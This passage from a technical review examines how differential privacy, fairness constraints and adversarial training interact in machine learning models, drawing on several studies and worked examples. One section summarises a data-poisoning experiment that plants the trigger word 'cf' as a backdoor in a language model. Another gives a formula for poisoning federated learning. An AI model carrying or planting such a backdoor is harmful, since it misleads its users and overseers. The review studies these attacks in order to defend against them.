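The other prediction was that explanations, which score how much each attribute influenced a decision, would reveal the make-up of the training data. Using only explanations, an attacker tried to distinguish models trained on data with 50% women from models trained on data with a different share. The attack was more accurate than guessing for most shares. When the other share was 10%, it was 70% to 74% accurate against a network with 733,000 parameters, but only 48% to 53% accurate against one with 5,800. This fits the theory, because larger networks can memorise more.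 But Duddu and colleagues didn't run the attack on predictions alone, so the result doesn't show that explanations add to the risk.

### Do the Amulet runs agree?

Researchers usually test each attack and defence with separate code, which makes results hard to compare. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) introduces a Python library that puts them in one framework. The library covers eight risks, including adversarial examples, membership inference, poisoned training data and differences between groups. Its defences include adversarial training, DP-SGD and a fairness method.

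The library's baseline results mostly agree with earlier work. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model kept 3.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.8% to 3.5% in the original paper. LiRA didn't work against a well-trained model of celebrity photographs, so Waheed and colleagues deliberately overfitted one. That model had 94% accuracy on training images and 77% on new ones. LiRA then identified 2.7% of the training images at a 1% false-positive rate, which supports the link between overfitting and leakage.

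Results on side effects are less consistent. Two factors in the Duddu framework suggest that adversarial training should make it harder to infer someone's race or sex, though Duddu and colleagues thought a third factor might determine the outcome. On census records, the attack that infers these attributes instead became about 2 percentage points more accurate for both. On face photographs, its accuracy for race rose from 67% to 72%, then fell to 68% at a larger training radius, while its accuracy for sex fell slightly. Waheed and colleagues regard changes of less than 5 points as insignificant and draw no firm conclusion. Adversarial training also worked badly on the faces, with only 33% robust accuracy at the radius where the attack on race was most accurate.

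They also suggest that adversarial training may make a model easier to copy by querying it, since copies often agreed with the original more closely as the training radius grew. But that experiment did not include copies of an undefended model for comparison. In a separate experiment that did, on census records and CIFAR-10, copies of the undefended model matched it about as closely as copies of robust models matched theirs, or more closely.

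Their clearest result concerns private training and poisoned data. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. An attacker had inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training examples and given them all the same label, so that the word would later trigger that label. The table shows how often this worked.

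| Poisoned examples | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD limits the influence of each example, so it can suppress a pattern that few examples share but not one that thousands share. Private training would have looked like an excellent defence in a study that used only 67 poisoned examples, but useless in one that used 3,367. Waheed and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure side effects directly because their strength and direction depend so much on the dataset, model and settings.

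### Features against privacy noise

Xu and Chen, in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, start from the privacy noise instead of memorisation. They analyse a small image network trained with DP-SGD. Each image has two patches, one containing a feature that indicates its class and the other containing random noise. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one, which makes four groups. If u is the list of numbers that makes up a group's feature, its feature-to-noise ratio is

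F = ‖u‖ / σₙ,

where ‖u‖ is the feature's length and σₙ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient. A weak feature or stricter privacy lowers the ratio.

They then prove an upper bound on each group's test loss. One part of the bound shrinks with longer training and another with more data. The part due to privacy is proportional to

m / (Λ · γ · F), with Λ = C / (‖u‖ + s√d).

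Here m is the number of neurons for each class, γ is the group's share of the data, and C is the clipping bound. Λ describes how much of the group's gradient survives clipping. The noise patch has d values with standard deviation s. Small groups with weak features therefore have the highest bound. A stronger feature also makes gradients longer, so clipping removes more of them, but the formula can be rewritten as

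(m · σₙ / (C · γ)) · (1 + s√d/‖u‖),

which always falls as the feature gets stronger.

This can be consistent with the finding that groups with large gradients lose the most accuracy, because the bound concerns a private model's total loss, not how much worse it is than an ordinary model. A group with a weak feature can also have large gradients, because the model keeps getting its examples wrong.

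Xu and Chen tested the theory on 450 artificial training examples. The last column below applies the formula to their settings, with the largest group's privacy term set to 1.

| Share of data | Feature length | Relative privacy term |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 4 | 1 |
| 22% | 2 | 2.7 |
| 22% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 11% | 0.5 | 13.3 |

As noise increased, test loss generally rose and the gaps between groups widened. Groups with stronger features had lower losses. However, the largest group also had the strongest feature and the smallest had the weakest, so most of the comparisons can't separate the effect of group size from that of feature strength. Under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, more noise made the model less robust for some groups but not all.

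The theory links noise to robustness through the size of the network's parameters. Each training step adds a random change to them, and these changes accumulate, so the parameters tend to grow. A neuron with larger parameters responds more strongly to a small change in the input, which helps an attacker. In the upper bound on adversarial loss, noise therefore adds a term proportional to

√(T · d) · σₙ · r / m,

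where T is the number of steps and r is the attack radius. (This leaves out a factor that depends on how the radius is measured.) Four times as many steps double the term if the noise stays the same. To keep the same privacy budget, the noise must also roughly double, which makes the term four times as large.

A higher upper bound doesn't prove that the loss itself is higher. Xu and Chen prove a lower bound for ordinary test loss but not for adversarial loss, so their theorem is compatible with Bu and Zhang's finding that some private classifiers were harder to fool than non-private ones.

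In a test on real images, they added a border to each picture and shrank it back to its original size. This made the object smaller and so, they argue, its feature weaker. They trained private models at ε = 3 and attacked them with PGD at a radius of 4/255.

| Padding | 0% | 26% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| MNIST, under attack | 95% | 89% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
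| CIFAR-10, clean | 58% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The MNIST experiment that showed this collapse had no non-private models for comparison. A smaller digit has fewer pixels to distinguish it, but the attacker can still change every pixel in the image, so a non-private model might also have become much easier to fool. A test of class size has the same problem. When Xu and Chen cut the number of 5s in the training data from 3,000 to 100, accuracy on 5s fell from 97% to 71%, and accuracy under attack fell from 97% to 60%. Some of that loss would probably occur without private training.

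Xu and Chen also question how far pre-training can help. In their model, private fine-tuning works less well the more the features in the private data differ from those in the public data, and a large enough difference can make pre-training worse than starting from scratch. To test this, they pre-trained networks on ordinary images and privately fine-tuned them on rotated ones. With no rotation, a large network (ResNet-18) reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one reached 70%. At 45 degrees, the large network reached only 43% and the smaller one 51%.

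This is a useful warning, but it doesn't overturn the chest X-ray results, where pre-training on everyday photographs worked well. Berrada and colleagues pre-trained on 14 million varied images, which probably gave the network features that suited many tasks. Xu and Chen used much smaller datasets in which every object was the usual way up. They also measured overall accuracy rather than gaps between groups.

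### Simple models and many models

If memorisation made models easy to fool, simple models that memorise little should be robust. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found the opposite for sparse models, such as decision trees with few branches. They proved that the information a tree holds about its training data is at most proportional to

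l · log d,

where l is the number of endpoints and d is the number of yes-or-no features. But a short list of rules can be very easy to fool. Suppose the first rule rejects anyone who has a certain feature. An attacker who can change that one feature can get anyone rejected, however good the other rules are.

A Rashomon set contains all the models that perform almost as well as the best one, typically within 1% to 3%. If someone finds an attack on one model, its owner can switch to another. The new model can do better on the attacked inputs only if it disagrees with the old one about some of them:

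difference in error ≤ share of attacked inputs on which the models disagree.

When Hsu and colleagues attacked the best decision tree, the trees that differed most from it tended to be the most accurate on the altered inputs. But publishing more trees helped an attacker reconstruct the training data, and a set of varied trees leaked more than a set of similar ones. Small neural networks showed the same trade-off. The reconstruction tests used training sets of only 100 records and up to 200 trees, so leakage could be much lower with realistic amounts of data.

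Here, robustness and leakage are linked by differences between models, not by how much any one model memorises. The leakage comes from disclosing the models, so an organisation could limit this by keeping the spare ones secret until it needs them. Hsu and colleagues also distinguish this leakage from membership inference. They proved that changing a few records leaves the Rashomon set almost the same if the performance threshold is loosened slightly. That suggests one person's data has little effect on the set, but it isn't a differential privacy guarantee, because changing a single record can still add or remove models near the threshold.

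### When less memorisation makes things worse

Private training is the hardest case for the memorisation theory to explain. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) shows that a privacy guarantee limits how much a model can memorise any example. Ignoring δ, this limit equals Kulynych and colleagues' bound on how differently a model behaves on training data and new data, so it is useful only when ε is small. If memorisation caused every side effect, private training should reduce them all. It reduces membership inference, but it often widens accuracy gaps between groups and can weaken robustness.

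Feldman's theory explains part of the accuracy loss. Many datasets contain many rare kinds of example, some of which appear only once. A learner can't distinguish a single example of a kind that will turn up again from a fluke, so it has to memorise both to get the recurring kinds right. In Feldman's example, 50,000 records are drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the records are then the only one of their kind, and a model that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Groups with more of these rare cases lose more accuracy. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), a later experimental study, also suggests that reducing memorisation affects accuracy.

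Memorisation can therefore make the model more accurate for a minority, even as it exposes their data. Duddu and colleagues instead describe memorisation of minorities as a cause of discrimination. Either can be true, because memorising an example helps only if similar people turn up later. In Chang and Shokri's experiments, the model often fitted a small group's training examples without becoming much better at classifying new members. The effect of memorisation on fairness therefore can't be represented by a single plus or minus sign.

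Feldman's argument also can't explain why private models did so badly on the digit 8, because a model trained on 500 examples of the digit doesn't need to memorise any particular one. Gradient misalignment and the feature-to-noise ratio are better explanations, because both concern how much a whole group contributes to training. The poisoning experiment supports this, since DP-SGD suppressed a pattern that 67 examples shared. It would apply the same clipping and noise to 67 people from a minority whose records shared a pattern.

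Memorisation explains even less about robustness. Duddu and colleagues treat closeness to the decision boundary as a sign of memorisation, but in their framework private training both reduces memorisation and moves examples closer to the boundary. Memorisation also doesn't easily explain why raising the clipping bound made one of Boenisch and colleagues' networks far easier to fool, since the limit on memorisation stayed the same.

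Two other side effects can arise without memorisation, so preventing memorisation would not remove them. In the example with two bell curves, the boundaries are calculated from the exact shapes of the curves, so there is no training data to memorise. Adversarial training still moves the boundary in favour of the compact class, and equalising clean errors still makes the classifier easier to fool.

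## Do studies of pairs miss effects that need all three?

Studies of pairs can miss effects that appear only when a developer combines private training, a fairness constraint and adversarial training. It is fairly easy to see how such effects could arise, but hard to measure them. The closest studies either leave out some of the models needed for a proper test or use "private" and "robust" in other senses, so they don't show how large these effects are.

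### Eight models

A full test needs eight models, one for every combination of the three methods. Here are invented figures for accuracy on the worst-served group:

| | Neither | Private training | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 80% | 74% | 70% | 60% |
| Fairness constraint | 83% | 78% | 72% | 55% |

The three-way interaction is the difference between the 55% accuracy with all three methods and the accuracy predicted from the other seven results. The prediction starts from 80%, the accuracy with none of the methods. Used alone, private training lowers accuracy by 6 points, the fairness constraint raises it by 3 and adversarial training lowers it by 10. Adding these changes to 80% gives 67%.

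Each pair then needs a correction. If their effects simply added up, private and adversarial training would together give 64%, but that model gets 60%, so the correction is −4. The corrections for the other pairs are +1 for privacy with fairness and −1 for fairness with robustness. The prediction for all three methods is therefore 67 − 4 + 1 − 1 = 63%, and the interaction is 55 − 63 = −8 points. Writing P, F and R for the three methods, the whole calculation is

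interaction = PFR − (PF + PR + FR) + (P + F + R) − none = 55 − 210 + 227 − 80 = −8.

In the table, the fairness constraint adds 3 points to the ordinary model, 4 to the private one and 2 to the adversarially trained one, but it takes 5 points away from the model that uses both other methods. Someone who had tested only the pairs would have expected a gain there too.

A study can measure all three properties without testing for an effect that needs all three methods. For example, Xu and Chen found that privacy noise made a network easier to fool for some groups but not others, which is a side effect of one method. Testing for a three-way effect requires eight results, one for each combination of using or not using the three methods, and nobody can assemble them from existing papers. Hayes and colleagues trained models with private training, adversarial training, both and neither, and Hansen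 and colleagues did the same with private training and group DRO. But the two studies used different data, networks and privacy budgets, and those differences could easily outweigh an interaction of a few points.

### Scale, chance and random variation

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose each method always doubles the error rate, so that accuracy is 95% with no methods, 90% with one, 80% with two and 60% with all three. In percentage points, the results for one and two methods predict 65% for all three, so there is an interaction of −5. In ratios there is no interaction, because each method doubles the error rate whichever others are in use. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many more people will get a wrong answer, while ratios may be better for judging whether the methods interfere with each other. The choice hardly matters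 in the first example, because multiplying error rates also predicts about 63%.

Accuracy near chance causes a different problem. On a task with two equally common labels, a model that has learned nothing gets about 50%. Suppose accuracy is 80% with no methods, 68% with any one and 56% with any two. The prediction for all three is 44%, but a model that guesses still gets 50%. The interaction is then +6, as if the methods helped each other, when in fact the model has become useless. The 55% in the first example is also close to chance, so the −8 may understate the conflict. (Chance is not a strict floor for a single group, since a model can misclassify nearly everyone in it.)

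The interaction also combines the random variation of eight results. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of s, and a researcher averages n runs of each model, the standard error of the interaction is

s · √(8/n).

With s = 3 points and one run per model, the standard error of the three-way interaction is 8.5 points, larger than the effect in the example. Ten runs per model reduce it to 2.7. The difference between two models has half the standard error for the same n, so detecting an equally large three-way interaction takes four times as many runs per model, with eight models instead of two. Extra runs also can't make up for a test set with only a few members of the worst-served group.

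Studying even pairs can take many training runs. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) tested whether private or adversarial training interferes with ways of proving who owns a model or dataset, such as hidden watermarks. They trained more than 1,000 models, with five runs for each single method and ten for each pair. They first tested whether a pair's results differed from those of the single method and, if so, whether the difference stayed within a preset limit, such as 10 percentage points of accuracy. A three-way study would also need to test against a preset limit, because failing to find an interaction in a few noisy runs doesn't show that it is small.

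Measuring privacy further increases the computation the experiment needs. Li and colleagues trained 128 models for each method they attacked with LiRA, so testing eight combinations the same way would take 1,024 models.

Szyller and Asokan also define conflict in a way that extends to any number of methods. A combination conflicts if its accuracy or any method's own measure of success falls outside set limits. This is a different question from whether the methods interact. Suppose three methods each reduce accuracy by 4 points, the losses add up, and the limit is a 10-point loss. Every pair loses 8 points and passes, but all three together lose 12 and fail. A developer who tested only the pairs would miss this failure, even though the interaction is zero.

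Their definition assumes that combining methods never achieves a goal better than using only the method designed for that goal. That isn't always true. In Hansen and colleagues' experiment, group DRO narrowed the hair-colour gap far more with private training than without it.

### One loss for all three goals

Rizk (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Framework for Machine Learning Trustworthiness*, a master's thesis, trained models for all three goals at once. The combined loss is

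ordinary loss + β · (change in predictions under attack) + λ · (largest demographic disparity).

The second term is the penalty from TRADES, with PGD as the attack. The third term uses the disparity, which is the largest difference, over all groups and labels, between the share of a group that the model gives a label and the share of everyone else who get that label. Rizk applied DP-SGD to the whole loss and calculated the disparity on 512 images treated as public, so that this calculation would use no privacy budget.

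A three-way interaction could arise from this loss because a single clipping bound covers all three terms. Suppose C = 1 and, for some example, each term has a gradient of length 0.7, at right angles to the other two. Any two of them have a combined length of 0.99, so DP-SGD clips nothing if the developer adds only the fairness term or only the robustness term. All three have a combined length of 1.21, so clipping shortens each by about 18%. Without privacy there is no clipping, so a study of only fairness and robustness would miss the effect too. In a real network, many gradients are already longer than C, so the effect would build up more gradually. Rizk did not test for it.

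The experiments used coloured MNIST, in which each handwritten digit is red or green. The model predicts the digit, and the colour stands in for a demographic group. Rizk trained a small network on 50,000 images, reaching ε = 2 after 20 passes over the data. The attack used ten steps of PGD with a radius of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

Rizk compared five ways of balancing the goals:

- **Fixed weights** use values of β and λ chosen in advance, between 0.5 and 5.
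- **Linear scalarisation** gives the three terms positive weights that add up to 1, with a different set of weights for each model.
- **Pareto MTL** adjusts the weights during training to steer each model towards a different region of possible trade-offs. Rizk's version handled only two terms, the loss on attacked images and the disparity.
- **EPO** also adjusts the weights during training, but aims for a specific balance among all three terms.
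- **COSMOS** feeds the weights into the network as an extra input, so that a user can change the balance after training.

Rizk trained two models with COSMOS and ten with each of the other methods, then looked for the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The table shows each method's best result on each measure.

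| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 89.5% | 55.1% | 16.7 |
| Linear scalarisation | 92.8% | 61.4% | 8.8 |
| Pareto MTL | 86.5% | 56.5% | 9.1 |
| EPO | 91.8% | 59.0% | 16.1 |
| COSMOS | 89.3% | 57.1% | 9.2 |

The figures in a row may come from different models, so perhaps no single model had 92.8% clean accuracy, 61.4% accuracy under attack and a disparity of 8.8 points.

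Rizk concludes that methods designed for several goals generally do better than fixed weights. Linear scalarisation did better on all three measures in the table, although fixed weights were slightly ahead on two measures of how stable the predictions are. But the two formulas are almost the same, because dividing the fixed-weight loss by 1 + β + λ gives three positive weights that add up to 1, as in linear scalarisation. The advantage therefore probably comes from the particular weights Rizk tried, or from the smaller loss, which produces smaller gradients that clipping reduces less.

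### Why the thesis can't isolate a three-way effect

Adding another goal seemed to make the existing ones harder to achieve. When Rizk trained private models for robustness as well as accuracy and fairness, fewer of them lay on the frontier between accuracy and fairness, although the best ones had a similar disparity. Adding fairness to private models trained for accuracy and robustness also made their predictions slightly less stable, with the smallest change under attack rising from 0.020 to 0.025, where 0 means no change.

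The frontier may be thinner because the models are spread across more goals, which is a simpler explanation than a conflict between the goals. Ten models trained with different weights on two goals cover the trade-off between them fairly densely. If ten models have to cover three goals, some will be trained with most of the weight on the third, and few of those will be among the best on the first two.

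A bigger problem is that every model had private training. The three-way interaction can also be written as the interaction of fairness and robustness with privacy, minus the same interaction without it:

(PFR − PF − PR + P) − (FR − F − R + none).

In the invented example, this is −9 − (−1) = −8. Rizk's experiments could at best provide the first of these two numbers. A fairness term that makes a private model less robust might reduce a non-private model's robustness by the same amount, in which case there is no three-way interaction.

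Differences in ε within the experiment don't fill this gap. Rizk kept the noise fixed and saved each model after every pass over the data, treating the earlier versions as the more private ones. But those versions had also learned less, and accuracy and robustness would probably have improved over the 20 passes even without noise. To separate the effect of privacy from that of training length, a researcher would have to train every model for the same number of passes and vary the noise.

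Early versions can also look more robust than they are. Rizk notes that a network that has learned almost nothing gives similar predictions for every image, so an attack barely changes them. This is a good reason to report accuracy under attack as well as the stability of the predictions.

The thesis doesn't report variation between runs, and several of the differences in the table are only 2 or 3 points. The guarantee of ε = 2 applies to each model separately. If the privacy losses are simply added, publishing ten models trained on the same records could bring the total ε to 20.

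The dataset is a mild test of fairness because an accurate model can ignore a digit's colour, whereas groups of people often differ in ways that are relevant to the prediction. This may be why Rizk found less tension between accuracy and fairness than between robustness and either of them. Rizk recommends repeating the experiments on larger datasets such as UTKFace and the CheXpert chest X-rays. That would help to test fairness, but the experiments would still need non-private models for comparison.

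### When the server can't see the data

*Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (Rance and Svoboda, 2025) concludes that hardening private training against attacks often makes models unfair. "Private" here refers to federated learning, which keeps people's data on their own devices, and most of the experiments had no differential privacy guarantee. The attacks come from participants who send the server harmful models during training, not from people who alter inputs to a finished model. Because the paper uses both terms differently from this report, its result is not direct evidence of a three-way conflict.

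In the attack they propose, a participant tries to make the combined model accurate on some data and inaccurate on the rest. Suppose three participants have equal amounts of data, and the server averages their parameters. The attacker wants the average to be x, and expects the other two to send something close to w. Sending 3x − 2w achieves this, because the average is then about

(3x − 2w + w + w) / 3 = x.

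The attacker can estimate w by training a model on similar data. Rance and Svoboda tested the attack against three defences. Krum discards models that are far from their nearest neighbours, and trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter. "Weak DP" limits the size of each participant's update and adds too little noise for a strong privacy guarantee. The table shows how much the attack widened the accuracy gap between the data it favoured and the rest, in percentage points.

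| Defence | Census records | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 85.2 |
| Krum | −1.7 | 6.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| Weak DP | 2.2 | 85.3 |

Krum and trimmed mean mostly kept the gap from widening, although the attack still cut overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 92% to 64%. The defences also created some unfairness of their own, but on real data it was severe only with weak DP. On the census records, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data grew by 0.5 points with Krum, 2 with trimmed mean and 52 with weak DP.

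The stronger evidence against Krum and trimmed mean comes from a tiny artificial task. Six honest participants trained a model to output 1 if either of two inputs was 1, and only one participant had examples of a particular input pattern. Both defences tended to reject this participant's model because it looked unusual. Accuracy was 100% on the other five participants' data but only 50% on this participant's. A fairness method that gives more weight to unusual participants can't help if the server has already discarded their contributions.

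This argument depends on all three goals. Robustness requires the server to reject suspicious models, and fairness requires it to keep unusual but honest ones. The server might be able to tell them apart by inspecting the data, but privacy prevents this. Rance and Svoboda point out that the same unusual model would be honest under one task and malicious under another, so no rule based only on how unusual a model is can always classify it correctly.

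They also tried rejecting any model that made the combined model less fair. On CIFAR-10, this limited the attack's effect on the gap to 0.3 points. On another small artificial task, however, the rule rejected an honest participant whose data would have made the combined model less fair in the next round but fairer in the long run.

*Fairis* (2026) deals with a related weakness in collaborative training, where an attacker can exploit the fairness rule that a server uses to combine contributions. Both papers give good reasons to consider privacy, fairness and robustness together in federated learning. But neither kind of attack involves adversarial examples, so the results don't show what would happen to a model trained with DP-SGD, a fairness constraint and adversarial training.

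### Looking for shared causes

In 2022, Gittens, Yener and Yung argued for studying "multilateral" trade-offs among accuracy, robustness, fairness and privacy. According to Rizk's summary, they propose training causal models, which learn what influences an outcome rather than what merely correlates with it.

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe each goal as requiring a model's behaviour to stay the same when something else changes. For fairness, that something is a person's group, for privacy it is one record in the training data, and for robustness it is the setting in which people use the model. The goals conflict when a model has to ignore a signal for one purpose and use it for another. If researchers know what causes what, they can remove the harmful part of the signal and keep the rest.

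They illustrate this with 6,000 simulated hospital patients. The model predicts who will be readmitted within 30 days, using age group, laboratory results, insurance type and an irrelevant measurement that varies between hospitals. Older and younger patients tend to have different insurance, so the model can use insurance as an unfair substitute for age. Laboratory results also vary with age, but for legitimate medical reasons.

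Adding noise to every input or adding a fairness penalty improved both privacy and fairness, because each made the model rely less on insurance, but each also reduced accuracy. A causal model that used only the laboratory results and the hospital did best on accuracy, fairness and privacy. A partly causal method, trained on data from more simulated hospitals, did best on a hospital outside its training data.

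The simulation suggests one way to predict how methods will interact. If two methods both reduce the model's reliance on insurance, the first leaves less reliance for the second to remove, so their effects shouldn't simply add up. But Binkyte and colleagues tested the noise and the fairness penalty only separately, so they have no result for the pair, let alone for all three methods. In their study, robustness meant performance at an unfamiliar hospital, not resistance to an attacker, and privacy meant protection against attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a patient's insurance.

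The set-up also favours the causal model. Binkyte and colleagues wrote the equations that generated the data, so they knew the true causes. They acknowledge choosing the example to make the conflicts clear, and they made insurance central to both fairness and privacy. With real hospital data, someone would have to work out the causes first and could get them wrong.

### Do harmful pairs imply harmful triples?

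Cresswell found harm between every pair of properties, and therefore argues that researchers should stop improving only one or two at a time. The review mentions only a few papers that considered more than two together. Cresswell proposes shared benchmarks that measure every property at once, and suggests treating training as a search for the best achievable trade-offs. Rizk had already tried such a search on a small scale.

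The harms in Cresswell's review are good evidence that developers should measure more than the property they are trying to improve. They aren't evidence of three-way interactions, because even if every pair of methods conflicted, the effects of single methods and pairs could still fully predict the result of combining all three. Cresswell also discusses the objection that pursuing so many goals at once is unrealistic. Testing every combination of five methods, each on or off, would require 32 models.

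Cresswell's advice to practitioners takes less work to follow. When they add a method, they should run ablations, which compare the model with and without it, and measure the effect on every other property. If a model already uses all three methods, this requires four models: the full combination and the three versions that each leave out one method. In the first example, leaving out the fairness constraint raises worst-group accuracy from 55% to 60%, so the constraint is doing harm. The developer can decide to remove it without knowing the size of the interaction.

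The most developed case that pairs are enough comes from Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*. (Duddu and Asokan also worked on the survey of side effects in the previous section.) They propose a set of rules, called Def\Con, for predicting whether two defences will work together without having to train any models:

1. Check whether both defences act at the same stage, which can be before, during or after training.
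2. If they do, predict a conflict when the second one changes the whole model or dataset, since it may overwrite the first one's work. Otherwise, predict that they are compatible.
3. If they act at different stages, check whether the first one relies on a weakness that the second one removes. For example, some watermarks are deliberate backdoors, and a later defence against backdoors would erase them. Predict a conflict only in such cases.

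The rules predict that a combination of three or more defences will work if no two of them conflict. This makes sense if conflicts arise only when one defence undoes another, because a set of three can then fail only if it contains a pair that fails.

The rules were right about seven of eight pairs that other researchers had already tested. Duddu and colleagues then tested 30 new pairs on pictures of clothes and faces, and the rules were right about 28, including one that worked only after retuning. Both mistakes were conflicts that the rules failed to predict. In one, a fairness constraint stopped a method for identifying stolen models from working. In the other, removing some of a network's parameters to disable backdoors also removed the robustness it had gained from adversarial training. Only seven of the 30 pairs conflicted, so the rules missed two of the seven conflicts.

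There is less evidence on larger combinations. Duddu and colleagues tested six sets of three defences and found that the defences in each set could work together. The rules had predicted success for all six, so these tests couldn't show how well the rules predict failure. None of the sets included DP-SGD, and none combined adversarial training with a fairness constraint.

DP-SGD, adversarial training and a fairness constraint all act during training and change the whole model, so the rules from Duddu and colleagues predict a conflict between every pair. Duddu and colleagues did not test these predictions. They excluded all ten pairs of defences that act during training because combining such defences usually means rewriting the training procedure, and their rules are for defences that a developer applies unchanged. Rewriting the procedure can work, as Bu and Zhang showed with private adversarial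 training of a linear classifier.

A yes-or-no prediction of conflict can also miss a collapse in one group's accuracy. Duddu and colleagues judge DP-SGD by its ε, which stays the same if a developer adds a fairness constraint without using more of the privacy budget. They consider accuracy separately, and only as an overall figure.

Three defences can also fail together without any one of them undoing another. If each causes a loss of 4 points and the losses add up, any two stay within a 10-point limit but all three exceed it. Similarly, three gradients added together can exceed a clipping bound even if any two stay within it. Checking pairs is a quick way to rule out bad combinations, but a developer still has to test the full combination before relying on it.
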